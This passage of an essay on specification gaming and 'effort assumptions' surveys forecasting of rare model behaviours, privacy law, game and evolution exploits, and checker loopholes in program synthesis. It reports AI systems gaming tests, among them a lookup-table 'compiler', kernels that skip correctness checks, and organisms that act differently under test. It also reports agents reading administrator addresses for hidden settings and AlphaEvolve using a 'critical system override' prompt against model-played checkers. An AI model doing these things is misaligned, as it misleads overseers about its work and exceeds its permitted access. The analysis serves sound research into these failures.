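The method was tested mainly on Claude models, using queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across the full range of test and deployment sizes, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

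A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and two-choice questions about conduct such as seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Where no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above one half, the forecasts were off by 0.14. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

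These results are enough to show that "it never happened in testing" is a poor reason to ignore a behaviour. They only cover deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with the same kind of queries in both. An agent that changes its approach after each failure violates the second condition. Someone must also define the behaviour before the forecasting starts, so the method can help an overseer who dismissed a strategy as too rare, but not one who never thought of it.

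### Laws and locks that rely on tedium

Institutions have long relied on effort to limit what people do, often without writing the limit down. When technology has removed the effort, courts have had to deal with the consequences.

*U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a US Supreme Court case, arose after a CBS correspondent and a press organisation asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company had alleged links to organised crime. The FBI kept such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. The journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to lose because arrests and convictions are public events. The Court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. If the information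 had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for it.

Medico stood to lose what the government called "practical obscurity". No law had made the scattered records secret, and anyone willing to travel from courthouse to courthouse could read them. The effort this took had protected privacy by accident, and the ruling replaced that protection with a rule for rap sheets on private citizens. The US Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee* quotes the Court as holding that the interest in keeping such rap sheets obscure "will always be high".

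Justice Samuel Alito described the same kind of protection in the US Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer, and followed its movements for four weeks. The majority found this to be a search because the police had physically intruded on his property. Alito agreed with the result but thought the intrusion was not the important issue. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would once have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have done it only in unusually important cases. People could therefore expect that the police would not, and mostly could not, do it to them. Cheap trackers made that expectation false without any change in the law.

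Three other justices joined Alito's opinion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the majority, agreed that long-term tracking in most investigations intrudes on reasonable expectations of privacy. She added that cheap, secret tracking escapes the ordinary checks on police abuse, such as limited resources and community hostility.

The majority raised a fair objection. Earlier cases suggested that the police could lawfully have watched Jones in person for four weeks, however many officers it took. If four weeks of tracking is too long, the majority asked, what about two days for someone suspected of selling stolen electronics, or six months for a suspected terrorist? High costs had kept long surveillance rare without anyone having to set a limit, but a written rule needs one. An overseer who decides to limit how many requests her agent sends to the sofa shop has the same problem. Two requests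 seem fine and 5,000 do not, but she has never had to decide where between them the limit should be.

Some computer security measures also depend on the effort an attack takes. In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), Anthropic advises companies to distinguish hard barriers from friction, meaning measures that make an attack tedious. It considers friction much less effective against an attacker that can grind through tedious steps, and recommends controls that would hold even if the attacker had unlimited patience. The advice draws on the experience of Anthropic's security teams and includes no measurements of how much less effective friction becomes.

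Friction can fail because it only raises c, whereas a hard barrier sets p to zero. In the sofa example, doubling the work per request would raise the agent's cost to 10 cents, still well below the 40 cents that a request is worth. The cost would have to rise eightfold before the agent had reason to stop. A $1 charge per request would be enough, and it would make little difference to a person who was already spending an hour.

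### Four related problems

Researchers already have names for several ways in which an agent's behaviour can fail to match a goal. One way to distinguish an effort assumption from these is to ask whether the problem would go away if each attempt took the agent as much effort as it takes a person. In the sofa case it would. Suppose the customer did picture 5,000 requests and dismissed the idea as absurd. She overlooked no option, the refund is exactly what she wants, and the agent is pursuing the goal she gave it, so her only mistake was her belief about effort.

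An unforeseen maximum can occur without such a belief. Yudkowsky uses the term in *Unforeseen maximum* for cases where the highest-scoring option is one the programmer never considered and does far less good than the option she expected. The boat that circled the lagoon is an example.

Yudkowsky's example is a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding an AI for finding better and better ways to compress its sensory data, and expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could do better by building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, then compress to almost nothing. This plan doesn't need thousands of attempts, and making each attempt take more effort would not rule it out.

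Yudkowsky also suggests that people miss such options because their minds search for normal and desirable ones, which fits the experiments on what comes to mind. An unforeseen maximum and an effort assumption can therefore occur together, when an option doesn't come to mind because it is so tedious. An effort assumption can also occur without an unforeseen maximum, since a strategy can be worth trying without being the best one available.

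Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how an agent whose preferred strategy is forbidden by an overseer may choose the most similar strategy that her wording doesn't cover. In Arbital's story, programmers tell an AI to make people happy. When they forbid it to give people heroin, it turns to cocaine. After they forbid every known drug, it sets out to invent a new one, and later it plans to pay humans to administer heroin.

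The argument applies to an agent that chooses actions for their consequences, in a world too complicated for an overseer to list all the similar strategies, as one could in tic-tac-toe. A commenter on the page objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then patch it with penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". That is a reasonable point about designing an AI from scratch, but people do give language-model agents instructions of the form "do this, but not that".

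Suppose a school bans phones in class, knowing that some pupils will message from their watches instead. The school has this problem but none of the others, because it foresaw the workaround and using a watch takes no special effort.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. A call centre manager might notice that the best staff have the shortest calls and start paying bonuses for short calls, knowing that some people will rush. Rushing saves them effort, and once they do it, short calls are no longer a sign of good service. Some writers apply the law more loosely to any proxy that fails when someone optimises it hard, which includes Schmidhuber's proposal. The stricter sense excludes his proposal because it applies only to measures that used to work, and nobody had tried his.

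Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the specification is correct. The agent learns a goal that matches the specification during training but differs from it in other situations. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot in buildings where the reception desk is always beside the front door, and rewards it for taking parcels to reception. The robot learns to leave them by the door. In a building with reception on the second floor, it still leaves them by the door and earns no reward. The robot would have gone upstairs if it had searched more thoroughly for reward, whereas in the sofa case a more thorough search leads to more requests.

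## Cases from games and simulated worlds

The sofa shop is made up, but real programs have found strategies that nobody thought to rule out. Many of the clearest examples come from games and simulations, where researchers can replay what happened. The cases below differ in what the designers took for granted, why a person would not have tried the strategy, how much search it took to find, and whether anyone blocked it afterwards. Most date from before 2025, when systems were much weaker than current agents and found nearly all their strategies by trial and error.

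### Moves with no apparent point

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games without knowing their rules. It starts from a short recording of Murphy playing, looks for numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the score or Mario's position in the level, and treats increases in them as a sign that it is winning. To choose its next ten frames of play, about a sixth of a second, it tries some 40 sequences of button presses and follows each with some 40 possible continuations, for a total of about 1,600 simulated continuations. An hour of computing produced 16 seconds of play.

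The program placed Tetris pieces badly, completed no lines, and paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it. It never resumed. Murphy's recording included presses of the start button, which he had needed to get through the menus. The same button pauses the game, so the program could choose to pause. Murphy seems to have assumed that a player who pauses will resume. Anyone can avoid losing by pausing, but a person who wants to play Tetris has no reason to leave the game paused.

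Murphy let the program keep using the pause button because he didn't like the idea of simply banning it. In another game, Bubble Bobble, the program had paused for about a thousand frames when it was in trouble, until it found a promising sequence, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. He suggested letting the program skip a turn instead, which would give it the same time to search.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures by repeatedly copying the best ones with random changes. In one story, from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with this seemingly pointless move won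 many games because the opposing programs expanded their boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

The other students had assumed that moves would be close together. A human player would see no use in a distant move, since it doesn't help make or block a row. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have been safe. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many games the discovery took or mention a fix.

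The Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops between the platforms of a pyramid, needed a much larger search. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a neural network to play it with a method from the 1970s. In each round, the method makes 798 randomly altered copies of the network, has each play one game, and blends the best 50 into the starting point for the next round. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours, enough for up to thousands of rounds and perhaps more than a million games.

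One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked, the game didn't move on to the second level, and the agent collected close to a million points, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens. The game's makers presumably assumed that finishing a level would lead to the next one, and the researchers assumed that the score would measure good play, as OpenAI had with its boat. A person who has finished a level has no reason to keep hopping around on it. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the developers of the original Q\*bert had not known of the bug after decades of play, though theirs was a different version.

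The discovery also depended on luck. Only one of three training runs scored this high, and the agent from that run scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report no fix.

### Gaps that opened again

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment of play, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching the boxes or ramps.

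After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Ten million rounds later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but at 380 million rounds the seekers began to "surf". A seeker would bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

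Surfing works because an agent in this simulation can push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. A child playing hide-and-seek can't drag a crate while standing on it, so it would hardly occur to her to try. The researchers had foreseen that agents might run away and set a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area, but they had no rule about riding boxes.

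The hiders countered surfing themselves by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter, but this only partly worked. Their rewards kept falling, and Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Anyone who had stopped the training at 110 million rounds, after the ramp defence appeared, would have seen no surfing, because the seekers took about three and a half times that many rounds to discover it.

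Overseers who patch a gap themselves may also have to patch it more than once. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by the researcher Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to hold their copying speed constant while he studied how well they withstood mutations. Whenever one mutated, he paused the system, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then started to rise.

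Ofria had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. He had assumed that an organism would behave the same way in the test as outside it. He first tried drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and eliminating, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

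In a similar story from the collection, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by the block that started lowest, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled over, which swung the lowest block high into the air.

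### A label left in view

Language models have read so much that they may need very little search to find a shortcut. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues described reasoning models that altered a chess game's environment instead of winning by ordinary play, though critics later questioned the prompt. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) accidentally discovered another shortcut in their own test and report rates for it in *CausalGame*.

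In a game by Chen and colleagues, an agent designs drones by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before it submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 more. The data are deliberately misleading. In some scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone, so the drones that return tend to have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna in response makes matters worse. The researchers wanted to know whether models could work this out by experiment.

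Some agents wrote suspiciously well-informed reports. The software that listed the permitted actions also revealed the scenario's internal name, which gave hints. DeepSeek V4 Pro saw a name containing "trap" and an abbreviation for "environment shift", and concluded that conditions would change between the experiments and the final test. In other sessions, the same model listed every address in the simulator's interface and used the administrators' addresses to read the true settings.

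Across 13 affected models, agents repeated the hidden name in their reports in 20% (Grok 4.20) to 62% (GLM-5.1) of trials. Stronger models generally did so more often. Drone survival rates were on average 18.5 percentage points higher with the leak than after the researchers removed it. These figures are somewhat rough, because an agent could use the name without repeating it or repeat it without using it. GLM-5.1's survival rate with the leak was 94%, well above the 78 to 85% that Chen and colleagues calculate for the best designs, and better design alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

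The researchers had assumed that agents would learn about the scenario by running experiments. A person might have done some of the same things the agents did. Many students would read a revealing label on an exam paper, though few people playing a game would go through every address in its software. Chen and colleagues prevented both behaviors by hiding the name and blocking access to the administrators' addresses.

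### Hard to find or hard to use

Effort explains only some of these cases. The test, as with the sofa, is whether the problem would disappear if each attempt took the agent as much effort as it takes a person. It probably would for Q\*bert and box surfing. A person would need more than 700 years to play 380 million rounds of hide-and-seek, assuming a minute per round.

In those two games the strategy is hard to find, whereas in the sofa shop it is easy to find but laborious to use. It takes the customer a second to think of asking again, but asking 5,000 times would take her years. A player who has seen surfing once, by contrast, can try it in the next round. Overseers who rely on a strategy being hard to find are therefore protected only until someone finds it.

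Effort explains little in the remaining cases. Pausing a game takes one button press, and reading a label is less work than running experiments. People also do what Ofria's organisms did, as when workers slow down while a manager is timing them. The overseers in these cases had not considered such strategies, but they were not relying on tedium to prevent them.

### An unlikely move that people welcomed

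AlphaGo's move 37 was also a move that a person was very unlikely to try, and a commentary on Google Arts & Culture describes it as contrary to all conventional teaching. AlphaGo had learned how people play from thousands of expert games, and Google reports that, by its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the move. AlphaGo had then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, which gave it evidence about moves that people had stopped considering. According to Google DeepMind (2026), about a hundred moves after move 37, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

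Human players were wrong here about what was worth playing, and people were glad to find out. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee Sedol, who lost the match, as saying that the move convinced him the program was creative. In Google's *8 years later*, he recalls being amazed by how the program played and notes that Go players around the world have since used it.

A low probability can't distinguish move 37 from the pause in Tetris. Lee's own move 78, two games later, had the same 1 in 10,000 rating and helped him win. That rating is also less remarkable than it sounds. About 325 points on the board were still empty at move 37, since the count includes both players' moves. If people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing each of 300 of those points, they would choose one of the 300 about 3% of the time.

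A more useful criterion is whether the overseers want to change the specification once they understand the strategy. Ofria changed his test and Chen and colleagues changed their software, but nobody proposed changing the rules of Go. The criterion also works for a case that looks like cheating. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose designers wanted it to keep walking after damage. The designers used a simulation to look for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any foot ever touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

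The walking robot's trick is much the same as the robot arm's with the Lego block. But the arm was supposed to build a stack, while the walking robot's designers wanted it to move by whatever means it had left, so they had no reason to forbid the trick.

Q\*bert is harder to classify. Someone who wants an agent that plays the game well would fix the bug, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing training methods by score. They present the result as evidence that their method can find "novel solutions".

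The test works only if someone has first seen the strategy and understood it. Go makes this easier than most tasks because every game ends with a clear winner. But during the game, some spectators thought move 37 was a mistake, and they had no quick way to check.

### What a collection of surprises can show

These cases show that such strategies exist, but they give almost no idea of how common they are. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody sent in the experiments in which evolution did what everyone expected. Ninety surprises would be 9% of the total if the researchers on those lists had run 1,000 experiments between them, but about 0.01% if they had run a million. Lehman and colleagues think the variety of the stories shows that such surprises are common, but the stories would be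 just as varied if surprises were rare.

The count could also be too low. They point out that researchers usually treat a result like this as a nuisance, fix the bug and never publish it. People also prefer stories that are fun to tell, and a creature that somersaults to a high score makes a better anecdote than a program that sends the same request 5,000 times. A collection of this kind therefore probably underrepresents strategies that are merely tedious, which would make it a poor guide to how often assumptions about effort fail.

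Details can change in the retelling too. The Q\*bert agent's second trick was to jump off the pyramid to lure an enemy after it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the jump costs the agent a life, but that the points for the kill win it back. Lehman and colleagues write that a bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers.

Some of the original studies do better because they report their failures. Murphy's paper appeared at a joke conference on April Fools' Day, but the work is real and documents every game he tried. The agent paused to escape trouble in two of the seven. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that their agent used a gap in one run in three, and Chen and colleagues give rates for each model. But even these figures only measure how often agents used an existing gap. Estimating how often new specifications contain one would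 require a sample of specifications that weren't chosen for being interesting.

| Case | What people took for granted | Why a person would not try it | Search | How the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing Tetris | A player who pauses will resume | A frozen game is no fun | About 1,600 simulated continuations per sixth of a second | Left open |
| Distant tic-tac-toe move | Moves fall near each other | It can't help make a row | Not reported | No fix reported |
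| Q\*bert bug | Finishing a level leads to the next | No reason to hop around a finished level | 798 games per round, ten hours on 400 processors | No fix reported |
| Box surfing | Nobody can move a box while standing on it | It's impossible in real life | 380 million rounds | Hiders locked the boxes, with partial success |
| Passing Ofria's test | Organisms act the same in a test as outside it | People do try this | Not reported | Tracking each line of descent, after random inputs failed |
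| Leaked scenario name | Agents learn from their experiments | Many people would read it | Very little | Researchers hid the name |
| Move 37 | Teaching had ruled out such moves | It looked like a mistake | Hundreds of thousands of games of self-play | Nobody wanted to close it |

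## Cases from program synthesis and mathematical search

In program synthesis, a computer writes programs, usually by generating candidates and testing them. One part of the system produces candidates by randomly changing existing code or prompting a language model. Another part, the checker, runs each candidate and accepts, rejects or scores it. The checker is the specification, so a candidate can do anything the checker doesn't examine. Researchers can rerun a checker and count its mistakes, so these cases have better figures than most of the stories from games.

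### Three clauses for sorting a list

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and her search returns the shortest program that her checker accepts. The checker tests only whether the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

She adds a rule that the output must be as long as the input. Now a program can pass by returning the right number of zeros. She adds that the output must have the same elements as the input, which excludes the zeros. But if this only means the same distinct values, a program given 3, 1, 1 can pass by returning 1, 3, 3, which is in order and has the right length. The rule has to be that each value occurs as often in the output as in the input, so that only the sorted list passes.

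She left these rules out at first because no programmer would have needed them. Anyone asked to sort a list knows that the result should contain the same numbers. Effort does little to explain why a programmer wouldn't return an empty list, since that is less work than sorting.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes a real case involving GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs. The tests for a faulty sorting program checked only that its output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list.

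The complete set of rules can still fail if the program can interfere with the checker. If the checker compares the output with the input list after the program has finished, a program that empties the input list and returns it will pass every test. To prevent this, the checker has to keep its own copy of the input.

### Repairs that delete the feature

GenProg starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It generates patches, or changes to the code, and looks for one that makes the program pass every test. In 2012, its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems by hand.

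| System | Patches examined | Correct output on all the test inputs | Correct repairs | Passing patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired two of the 105 bugs.

The other 304 GenProg patches gave wrong output on the tests meant to check them, and passed because of two faults in the checking. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported finishing without an error. A patch could produce the wrong image and still pass, and 137 patches did something like this. The other 167 patches were for the programming language PHP. The script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP. If a patch broke PHP badly enough to crash the script,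 the checker could count the crash as a pass, because it ignored the part of the result that recorded crashes.

Most of the 110 patches that did pass just removed functionality. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature and no other test used that feature, so deleting the feature was enough to pass. One libtiff bug was a faulty security check that sometimes rejected harmless input. GenProg deleted the check, which brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

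Qi and colleagues point out that such tests may be good enough for human developers, who understand what the program is for and want to repair it. A developer can see that deleting a security check doesn't fix the program, so nobody writes a test to make sure the check is still there. But developers who can't find a memory bug do sometimes delete the code that releases memory, as two of the patches did.

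Better tests did not improve GenProg's repairs. Qi and colleagues corrected the checking, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. One likely reason is that the changes available to GenProg could rarely express a correct repair. They also built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three of the 105 bugs, one more than GenProg.

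### A faster program that skipped the check

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A checker compared each kernel's output with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the search favoured the fastest kernels that passed. The company claimed these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code.

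Outside readers tested the kernels and could not confirm the speeds. *AI CUDA Engineer*, a web page reproducing Sakana AI's update of 22 February, credits one of them with finding that the system had cheated. According to Hackster.io's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a memory exploit in the checking code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI apologised and made the checker stricter. Its revised account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, acknowledges that existing kernel tests have exploitable loopholes and introduces a new set with more varied conditions. The summary claims only that the kernels beat PyTorch in practical applications, without giving a multiple.

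A search for speed is especially likely to end on a program like this. Reading the input and doing the arithmetic takes some minimum time, and a kernel that skips this work can finish sooner. If it still passes the correctness check, it scores higher than a kernel that does the work.

### Mathematicians against their own search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and asks a language model to write variations on the best of them. A checker supplied by the user scores each new program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. The mathematicians also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which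 the system exploited loopholes in their checkers.

One problem concerned graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. The task was to find how small a graph's share of all possible triangles can be, given its share of all possible lines. Mathematicians already knew the curve that gives the answer, and the aim was to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. The system had to supply 100 graphs, each giving a point on or above the curve. The checker joined neighbouring points with straight lines and gave better scores for smaller areas underneath.

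AlphaEvolve achieved an area smaller than the area under the true curve, which should have been impossible. The curve is a row of arches, and a straight line between two points on an arch passes below it. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the straight lines cut off as much of the arches as possible.

The curve never falls as the share of lines grows, and its slope is never more than 3. The mathematicians used these facts to fix the checker, drawing a horizontal line to the left from each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve lies on or below all of these lines, so the area beneath them can't be smaller than the true area. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right answer. Georgiev and colleagues had spotted the mistake quickly because they knew the best possible score. On an unsolved problem, they wouldn't have had that warning and might have mistaken a false record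 for a discovery.

Other loopholes came from rounding and sampling. One question was whether every corner of a polygon can have four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first checker accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot. The mathematicians then divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding the corners together worsened the score. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise exploit numerical errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel.

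The moving sofa problem is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A checker that tests the sofa's position only at separate moments would let part of the sofa pass through a wall between those moments. The mathematicians counted only the parts they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this stricter checker, AlphaEvolve still found a three-dimensional sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate.

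Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's users, warns about penalties that are too small. If the score is S − w × P, where P measures how badly a solution breaks a constraint and w is the weight on that penalty, then breaking the constraint raises the score whenever it adds more than w × P to S. The guide recommends a much larger w. When Georgiev and colleagues packed squares into a larger square, they gave any overlapping arrangement a score of minus infinity, so no gain could make up for it. Here again, a finite penalty only adds friction, whereas a score of minus infinity is a hard barrier. The drawback of a hard barrier is that the search can't tell which failed attempts came close, as it could with a smooth score.

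Some checkers contained language models, and AlphaEvolve came to produce programs that manipulated them. In one logic puzzle, three guards stand before doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements.

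AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules. But cheap language models played the guards, and the questions confused them, so the programs won only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed attacking the simulation itself and tried asking the guards to answer as if they were the truthful one, which earned $98. The winning question, which began by announcing a "critical system override" that suspended the guard's personality, earned the full $110 every time.

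As with the wordings for the sofa shop, the score showed which attempts came closer. A person playing the game with friends would be unlikely to think of telling the liar that his lying had been suspended, and would probably be embarrassed to try seven versions of it.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

A programmer who asks an agent for tens of thousands of lines of code can't read them all, so she relies on tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading this can be. They set coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features and run them as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would, without requiring anything that the written task did not. The measure was

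gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 for some tasks over 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

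The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

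Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping records couldn't use columns from a join of two tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking. That seems too broad, since an honest programmer who found the task hard could make the same mistakes. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. ImpossibleBench avoids this ambiguity by using tests that contradict the written task, so any pass must be a shortcut (Bouke, 2026, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*).

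More search did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels. The agents saw how fast a kernel ran by itself, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks where agents sped up the kernel but not the training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

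When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents additional tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed every test in a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, but only 83.3% of the hidden tests. It handled valid programs well. Most of its failures were on invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, which it compiled without reporting an error. Every program in the standard suite was valid, so the suite never tested whether a compiler rejects invalid ones.

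*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how often an ordinary checker has a gap that an agent can exploit, which the cases above do not show. It reports an audit of 1,968 tasks from five collections used to test command-line agents. Frontier models, given only the task description, could cheat the checker in 323 of them, or 16%. The true rate for these tasks is probably higher, because the audit counts only the gaps that those models found.

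### Odd instructions that were correct

The same method can produce strange programs that people are glad to have. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that searched for the shortest sequence of machine instructions to compute a given function. It went through the possible sequences from shortest to longest, ran each on test inputs and discarded those that gave a wrong answer.

One target was the sign function, which gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number. A programmer would normally compare the number with zero and jump to a different instruction in each case. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps. It uses two storage locations, A and B, and the carry, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed. A starts with the input, x, and B can start with any value.

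| Instruction | x positive | x zero | x negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A to itself | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = 0, carry 0 | B = 0, carry 0 | B = −1, carry 1 |
| Replace A with 0 − A − carry | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Add B and the carry to B | B = 1 | B = 0 | B = −1 |

Few people would look for a method that subtracts a number from itself to recover a leftover bit, and trying every short sequence by hand would be very tedious. But nobody needs to forbid the result, because the user wanted the right answer for every number in as few instructions as possible, and the table covers every case. GenProg's deletions were also short and unexpected, but its tests covered only a small part of what users wanted from the program.

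### When a specification can be complete

A complete specification of sorting is that, for every list, the output must be in order and contain each value as often as the input does. A programmer can write this in a formal language and require a proof that the program meets it. A proof assistant such as Lean then checks every step of the proof mechanically. Requiring a proof rules out a lookup table, which can pass any finite set of tests but can't sort every list.

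With a specification like this, the overseer doesn't have to imagine what the agent might try, because a sound checker will reject a false proof even if the agent makes ten million attempts. Georgiev and colleagues used this approach for one problem about finite sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second system worked out a proof, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The researchers found the proofs for the four- and five-dimensional versions too hard to translate with the tools they had in 2025, so they checked those by hand.

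This works when success depends only on a precise relation between input and output, but often other things matter too, such as running time. A program that tries every possible ordering of a list until it finds the sorted one satisfies the formal definition of sorting. For 20 numbers, it might have to try about 2.4 billion billion orderings, which would take 77 years at a billion per second. No programmer would write such a program for real use, so it is easy to forget to specify a time limit.

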